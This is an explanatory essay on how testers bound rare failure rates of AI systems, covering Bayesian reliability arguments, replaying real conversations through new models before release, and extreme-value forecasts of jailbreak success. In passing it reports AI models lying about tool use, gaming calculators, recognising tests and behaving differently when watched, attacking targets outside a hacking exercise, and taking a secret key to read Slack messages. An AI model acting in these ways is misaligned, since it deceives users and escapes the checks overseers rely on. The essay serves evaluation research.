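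Even a short run of clean tests greatly reduces the worst-case chance of failure, because one success rules out a system that always fails. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst remaining case is a 1% prior chance of a failure rate near one in 1,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a lower one would do less harm. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use falls from 1% to about 1.4 in 100,000. The tests alone would have supported a claim of only three in 1,000, so this result depends mostly on the expert's opinion.

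The general method is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The mathematics then considers every complete set of beliefs that fits them and reports the least favourable answer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a version in which the assessor has some confidence that the developers met an ambitious engineering goal. Say the goal was one failure in 10 million uses and the requirement is one in a million. In the worst case, a system that met the goal only just met it, and a system that missed it also just misses the requirement. The number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the requirement is then:

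| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |

An assessor who is already 90% sure can skip about three-quarters of the plain 3.0 million, but one who is 50% sure can skip none of it. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a more extreme case. In their example, an assessor who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test.

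### Believing that there is no fault at all

A prior is most powerful when it includes a real possibility that the software has no faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. Let f be the probability that the software is free of faults, and q its failure rate if it isn't. The chance that it survives n uses is:

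f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If f is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

The assessor may still worry about the second term, since nobody knows q, but a failure-free record helps even if q has its worst possible value. If f is 90% and the software has already survived some number of uses, the chance that it survives the same number again is at least 97%, whatever q is, and the chance that it survives ten times as many is at least 93%. An assessor who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put these chances at about 50% and 9%.

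Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification works in stages. Test flights before approval might number only 1,000, while all the aircraft of one type might make 100 million to a billion flights. At approval, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without failures then supports confidence in the next six, when there are more aircraft. They offer this as a theory to be tested by asking certifiers what values of f they would accept and comparing these with the service record.

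### Prior belief about a trained network

People gain confidence that aircraft software has no faults by examining its requirements, design and code, and tracing each to the others. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Learned software has no written rules to trace, so an assessor would need another reason for confidence.

For a language model, the belief would usually be false as well as hard to support. A model that samples from its full range of probabilities gives every possible next fragment of text a chance above zero, so any harmful sentence could appear, though the chance may be tiny. If "no fault" is defined strictly, f is therefore zero and the term that doesn't decay disappears. Many services exclude the least likely fragments, which makes some outputs impossible, but this removes unlikely text whether or not it is harmful.

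The argument can still apply to conventional code around a model. Suppose an agent can delete files only through a small permission check that engineers have examined thoroughly. They might have good reason to think it very likely that no input gets past the check. This conclusion would cover unauthorized deletion, but not bad advice or a harmful action that the check permits.

An assessor could instead use the record of the developer's earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes out of ten. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and they point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. D'Amour and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest the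 assumption is even weaker for learned software, because systems trained in the same way differed on unusual inputs. Language models also lack a record of ten clean successes; GPT-5.1, for example, was released with a failure that nobody had listed.

A modest prior is easier to defend. If a developer has measured the same failure in five earlier models on similar traffic, and the rate was always between one in 5,000 and one in 20,000, the developer can reasonably expect a similar rate in the sixth. But this prior gives little information about failures at one in 10 million, because the earlier measurements didn't cover failures that rare. To justify a strong prior about a very rare failure, someone must already have bounded its rate in other systems, which requires the kind of testing that the prior was supposed to replace.

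### When the test inputs differ from real use

The bound of 3/n applies to the mix of inputs in the test. If no input is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the bound for real use is at most 3k/n. In the earlier medical chatbot example, dose questions were 50 times as common among pharmacists as among the public. Three million failure-free tests on public traffic show a failure rate below one in a million for the public. Even if pharmacists ask the same sort of dose questions as the public, the test shows only that the chatbot fails them less than once in 20,000 uses.

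If the test leaves out some inputs, k is infinite and the formula gives no limit. When 1% of real use is missing from the test, the system could fail on all of it, so the worst-case failure rate stays at 1% or more however many failure-free tests cover the other 99%. Often the tester doesn't know what is missing. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to describe the demands of one environment well enough to convert a reliability figure for it into a figure for another.

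The exception is a system with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. Ashmore calculates that a modest 32-core computer could, within a day, try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values. The mix of inputs then makes no difference, because every input has been tested.

### When tests repeat each other

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 question templates and has a program fill in each one 3,000 ways with different names and places, producing 3 million prompts. If the model's failure depends only on the template, the developer has really run only 1,000 different tests, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

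To study this kind of dependence, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number. Call it r, the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. The chance of n clean tests is then:

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − r)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If r equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If r is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and about 30 million clean tests provide as much evidence as 3 million independent ones. If r is 1, the first result determines all the others, so a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses has almost a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

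Salako and Zhao consider assessors who mostly believe that their tests are independent but allow a 5% chance that results tend to repeat. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, confidence in the system rises with the first clean tests, then falls towards zero. Confidence falls because even a good system with a tiny failure rate should eventually fail if the tests are independent. A very long clean run is better explained by tests that are all easy for the system or a grader that is missing the failures.

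This is the least favourable reading of the evidence, so confidence need not collapse in practice. The model also links only neighbouring tests, so it cannot represent a failure that comes back every winter. Even so, a tester with a very long clean run should check that the tests can fail, for example by running them on a system with known faults. The follow-up paper by Salako and Zhao reports cases in which a system with no failures earns less confidence than one with a few, presumably because scattered failures are evidence that the tests work.

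### When the grader misses failures

Suppose a grader catches each failure with probability one half, regardless of its kind. If the true failure rate is p, the rate of detected failures is p/2. A test of n uses with no detected failures shows with 95% confidence that p/2 is below 3/n, so p is below 6/n. The tester therefore needs 6.0 million clean results to claim a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, or 9.2 million for 99%.

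That assumes the tester knows the grader's detection rate. In practice someone has to estimate it, perhaps by giving the grader 20 known failures. If it catches ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 30%. At 30%, the bound is about 10/n, and its guaranteed confidence is only 90% because it depends on two 95% claims both being true.

A grader can also miss half of all failures by missing every failure of one kind, such as insults in Welsh, while catching every insult in English. More testing doesn't help, because three million clean results would show that English insults are rarer than one in a million but would put no limit on the rate of Welsh ones. The 20 known failures would not reveal the problem either if they were all in English. Before doubling the number of tests to make up for a weak grader, a tester therefore has to find out whether the grader's misses are spread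 across all kinds of failure or concentrated in a few.

### When the system changes

A failure in testing usually leads to a repair, which produces a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, so for a safety-critical system the only safe course is to restart the count of failure-free tests from zero. The case for restarting is stronger for learned software, where a repair usually means further training.

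Engineers have tried to avoid this by extrapolating the improvement from one repair to the next. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.6 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to another program's chance of failing on an input, which fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the curve continued, the program would reach the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

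A deployed chatbot can also change without retraining, such as when the developer edits its standing instructions, connects it to a new tool or alters the filter on its answers. Under a strict reading of the statistics, the tester would have to start counting failure-free tests from zero after each change. A tester who keeps the old results is assuming that the change didn't affect rare failures, and needs separate evidence for that.

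### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The bounds so far concern failures that the grader can recognize. A different estimate deals with new kinds. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone examines n uses and sorts every failure by kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next use shows a kind nobody has seen yet is:

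(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

This works because, if we shuffle the n uses, the last one shows something new only if its kind appears exactly once in the sample. The share of uses whose kind appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the last use shows something new, and the chance for the next use should be about the same.

For example, reviewers might read 100,000 conversations and find 40 failures of 12 kinds, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is five in 100,000, or one in 20,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be about 50 failures of unfamiliar kinds on the first day. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases. It also doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are or how bad they might be, only their total chance.

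If the reviewers find no failures, the estimate is zero, but that doesn't prove the system is safe, and the 3/n bound is a better guide. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort failures into kinds. If they split "misleading the user about tools" into five kinds with one case each, the number of kinds seen once goes up even though the system hasn't changed. Reviewers can also count only the failures they notice.

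The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watches for crashes. A fuzzing run that finds no crashes gives no failures to sort, so Böhme counts the parts of the code that the inputs reach. If 20 branches were each reached by only one of 10 million inputs, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about two in a million. If any new crash must come from code that no input has reached, the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than that. Böhme calls this chance of a new discovery the residual risk.

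Many fuzzers generate more inputs like the ones that recently reached new code. Böhme and his colleagues found that the ordinary estimate can then be far too low, because the chance of reaching a given fault rises during the run. The method is also harder to apply to a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code and the tester has to choose another way to classify behaviour. A fuzzer's residual risk is the chance that its own next input finds something new, so the estimate describes the risk to users only if the inputs come from real use.

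## Replaying real conversations before release

To estimate how often a system will fail in real use, a tester needs inputs that resemble real use, which most test suites for language models don't provide. Developers write prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or collect old conversations that went badly. These suites cover failures somebody has already thought of. Because they consist mostly of difficult cases, their failure rates can be hundreds of times the rate in ordinary traffic, as was the case for harassment by GPT-5.4. Models can also recognise many tests, and may behave differently in them.

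Williams and colleagues try to avoid all three problems by taking their inputs from ChatGPT traffic. Their method, Deployment Simulation, replays old conversations through a new model before its release and forecasts how often the model will misbehave. The developer can check the forecast once people are using the model.

### How a replay works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 will soon replace it. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Williams and colleagues label the result 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that writes the reply first and the source of the conversations second.

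An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour the developer doesn't yet track, and the developer adds any important ones to its list. For each kind on the list, the developer finalises the grader's instructions. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same graders on a sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the flagged share with the forecast.

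The new model, GPT-5.4, writes only the last reply in each replayed conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, and the replay doesn't show how the user would have responded to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments. But their graders judge only the final reply, so this result is weak evidence about failures that take a long exchange to develop.

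The test of the method covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each forecast needs an earlier model's traffic, so these four releases allow three sets of forecasts. The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine involved the model misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished work it had not done.

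### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. For a failure that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

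Both figures are less impressive than they look. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that separates the common from the rare will produce a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. On these two measures, a developer who skipped the simulation and assumed the rates would stay the same would have done about as well.

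Williams and colleagues had chosen that assumption in advance as a baseline to beat. For each kind of failure, they scored a forecast rate p against the K flagged replies in a sample of N:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and a forecast scores badly if it gave the actual count a very low probability. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds, but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time.

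A few kinds of failure show how uneven the forecasts were (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, an increase that someone relying on the old rate would have missed. But its forecast for fabricated facts was too low, and the resulting loss in score nearly cancels the gain from lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit in the score. Its real rate tripled, while the forecast suggested that the problem had almost disappeared.

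The method did better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the scores couldn't show a change.

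The better result may be partly because the direction comes from comparing two simulations. If the replay always underestimates how often a failure occurs, both simulations will be too low, but comparing them can still give the right direction. When the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in eight of 14 cases and the hard prompts in nine.

The forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates follow the same pattern. The simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's rates for eight of the 11 kinds of failure that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This is an advantage, because large changes matter most to a release decision. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so they can't tell which forecasts to prefer.

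### How far the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blinded

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. The headline forecasts were therefore made after the release but without knowledge of the outcome.

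After seeing the outcome, they found two mistakes in their analysis. One had made the hard-prompt baseline too weak. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. The results at each stage were:

| Stage | Closer than old rates | Closer than hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
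| Forecasts from before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecasts, outcome unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the mistakes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts that existed on release day did not significantly outperform either baseline. The revised forecasts outperformed the hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues caution that this result no longer counts as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the data. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which supply nine of the 13 large changes, were retrospective from the start.

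A second blinded test would help, but OpenAI missed its first chance to run one. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it had changed the simulation so much since forecasting GPT-5.5's rates that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. It promises to prioritize such checks.

### Why forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations through it. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate, apart from chance, had to come from the replay. They call this the fidelity error. The effect of the change in conversations is the difference between the replay on GPT-5.2's traffic and the replay on GPT-5.4's. The two effects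 multiply:

forecast / real = (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4) / real

The largest errors came mainly from the replay itself. With perfect fidelity, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. By July, OpenAI reported median fidelity errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

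This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users will do. But the evidence comes from four similar chat models released within about seven months. Even in that period, the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from edits to the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2's conversations up to the end of January to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour in mid-March. They now think using only the most recent traffic would probably have been better.

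### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine a test even if the prompts were perfectly representative. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, they looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

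| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first measure shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted while working. The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

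On the other two measures, awareness was somewhat lower in the replay than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of the announcement by Williams and colleagues attributes this to tool errors and other unexpected events in real use, which can lead a model to suspect a test. If that is right, the lower figure is partly due to a flaw in the replay, which left out some of these confusing situations.

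It is harder to establish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, concludes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The version on OpenAI's site cites work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the company warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the result.

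Two outside groups had the same problem with a much newer model. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions were more explicit, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. A model that attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake might be harmless in real use, but in earlier real incidents,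 models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds.

A model's awareness of being tested can therefore make its measured failure rate too low, if it behaves well for an examiner, or too high, if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Researchers can't correct for this error without knowing its direction. To measure the effect, they would have to change that belief while keeping the task the same, and neither outside group's results come from such an experiment.

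### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but an agent that writes software also uses tools, whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the true result.

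To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated endings of a session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both models, so the result may partly reflect tuning. In later work with newer models, OpenAI reported 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

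The original session helps the simulator most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model does something unexpected, such as opening a system the old one never touched, the simulator has little to copy. Its responses are therefore likely to be least reliable in the sessions that matter most for finding surprising failures.

Even so, the method has produced useful warnings. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that it would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of staff use showed increases similar in size to those forecast. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took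 a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The last comparison is rough because the original sessions came from several models. Williams and colleagues found nearly equal rates in replayed and original chats for GPT-5.2, but that result does not clearly extend to Astra's coding tasks. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This excludes only the awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

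### Replays by outsiders

Private conversations are available only to the company that holds them, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Researchers gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic. The WildChat replay was right 63.9% of the time in predicting which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

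Some forecasts missed by much more than the average error of 2.44. In a wider comparison that included the older model o3, Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

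Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it made errors about three times as large for one category, concealed uncertainty. That makes sense, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model was uncertain.

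Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predated the behaviour by at least a year. Old conversations can therefore expose a new failure if they contain requests that provoke it.

### The rarest failure a replay can find

OpenAI says its experiments are limited to behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier models were each about that size, so a behaviour at that rate would appear once per sample on average. Many such samples would contain no cases, and a single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate. This limit applies to known failures, for which a grader already exists.

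For new kinds of failure, the preregistered threshold of about 0.003% is nearly six times as high. Williams and colleagues derived it from three assumptions: the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times, there are no more than ten new kinds, and the chance of missing any of them should be at most 5%. Each kind can therefore have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20, or a rate of 0.00286% (one in 35,000) in 700,000 conversations. A new behaviour at one in 200,000 would appear only three or four times, too few for the audit to find it reliably.

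The threshold also applies to the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations after release. A replay before release would need to be just as large to support the same claim. With 200,000 replayed conversations, the same rule gives a threshold of one in 10,000. The assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times is also largely untested.

Using larger samples, or oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for that afterwards, would lower these limits. Neither would reveal failures in uses that don't yet exist. People stop asking for things that a model can't do, so old conversations contain few requests that only the new model could carry out. If the next model can work unattended for a day or control a new kind of software, people will give it tasks that no earlier conversation contains.

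Replaying a chat between one user and one model cannot show how separately assigned agents find each other and coordinate, because the chat contains no other agent. OpenAI began developing tests of this behaviour after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, while working on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. To test such behaviour before release, someone has to imagine the situation and build it.

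## Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

OpenAI's replays could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, because counting failures requires seeing some. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to learn from inputs that haven't yet caused a failure. If a tester tries 1,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and the model refuses every time, each prompt still has an elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model fail. That might be one in a billion for one prompt and one in 100 for another. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise predictably with the number of inputs, so a tester can extend the pattern to inputs nobody has tried.

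### The largest of many draws

The average of many random draws tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what the individual draws look like. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the largest draw. If the largest of n draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable pattern as n grows, that pattern is Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. With a Gumbel tail, the chance of exceeding a level falls by about the same factor with each equal step up. With a Fréchet tail, it falls more slowly, so a new record can be many times the old one. A Weibull tail has a hard upper limit. Engineers use the theory to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of river records.

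The theory doesn't determine which type applies to a particular language model, or how many draws it takes for the pattern to appear. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls along a power law as developers use more computing power. Searching more inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest it might follow a similar law. The analogy doesn't prove the assumption, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

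### Fitting and extending the line

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.99 become scores of about −1.93, −1.53 and 4.60. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. With a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line at high scores:

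ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, so −ln n = a·Q(n) + b, and:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability gives:

−ln p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 0.01. Then −ln p has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

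| Number of inputs | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Jones and colleagues mistakenly print the formula for Q(n) with ln n − b instead of ln n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method independently and give the correct sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The wrong sign would change the forecast for 10,000 inputs in this example from 0.046 to 0.99, so the original experiments presumably used the correct formula.

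The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points. In a sample of 1,000, those ten run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level, and the fit doesn't use the other 990. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which few risky inputs the sample happens to include. If the riskiest of the 1,000 inputs in the example had a probability of 0.02, the two-point forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 0.29 instead of 0.13.

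### Three measures from one curve

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, and Jones and colleagues forecast it by converting Q(n) back into a probability. The same curve gives the behaviour frequency, the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which is roughly 1/n at the n where the curve reaches that threshold. In the example, the curve reaches one half at about 47 million inputs, so about one input in 47 million would fail more than half the time.

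Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure in n uses, depends on the whole curve. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing inputs at random. They use measured probabilities for common inputs and the fitted line for inputs too rare to appear in the sample. In the example, the 100 riskiest of 100,000 inputs have forecast failure probabilities between 0.01 and 0.13. Together they would produce about 2.5 failures on average, so the chance of at least one is about 92%.

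### How the forecasts turned out

For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The worst-query tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, then measured the actual value. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the top ten.

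They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. This time they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and combined them with 107 two-option questions. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

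| Forecast | Average error, fitted line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.15-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The fitted line clearly beats the baseline, most of all on behaviour frequency, where a small error in the tail produces a huge error in the forecast. For misuse, 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was still 50-fold, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Those misses involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86%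 of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of the worst-query misuse cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. For a release decision, a forecast that is too high is usually safer than one that is too low, but it can still mislead a tester who uses the forecasts to compare options. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

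For most of the misuse results, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, or of a keyword within it, because sampling many answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. This is a proxy, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average error in worst-query risk was about 1.5-fold, compared with threefold for assuming that no prompt in the larger set would exceed the highest probability in the sample. When no prompt in the sample succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases, a figure that doesn't count false alarms.

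A hundred answers are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of one in a million from zero, so this more realistic version is limited to behaviours that are already fairly easy to produce. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a less compute-intensive way of estimating small probabilities with the same kind of forecast for unseen queries.

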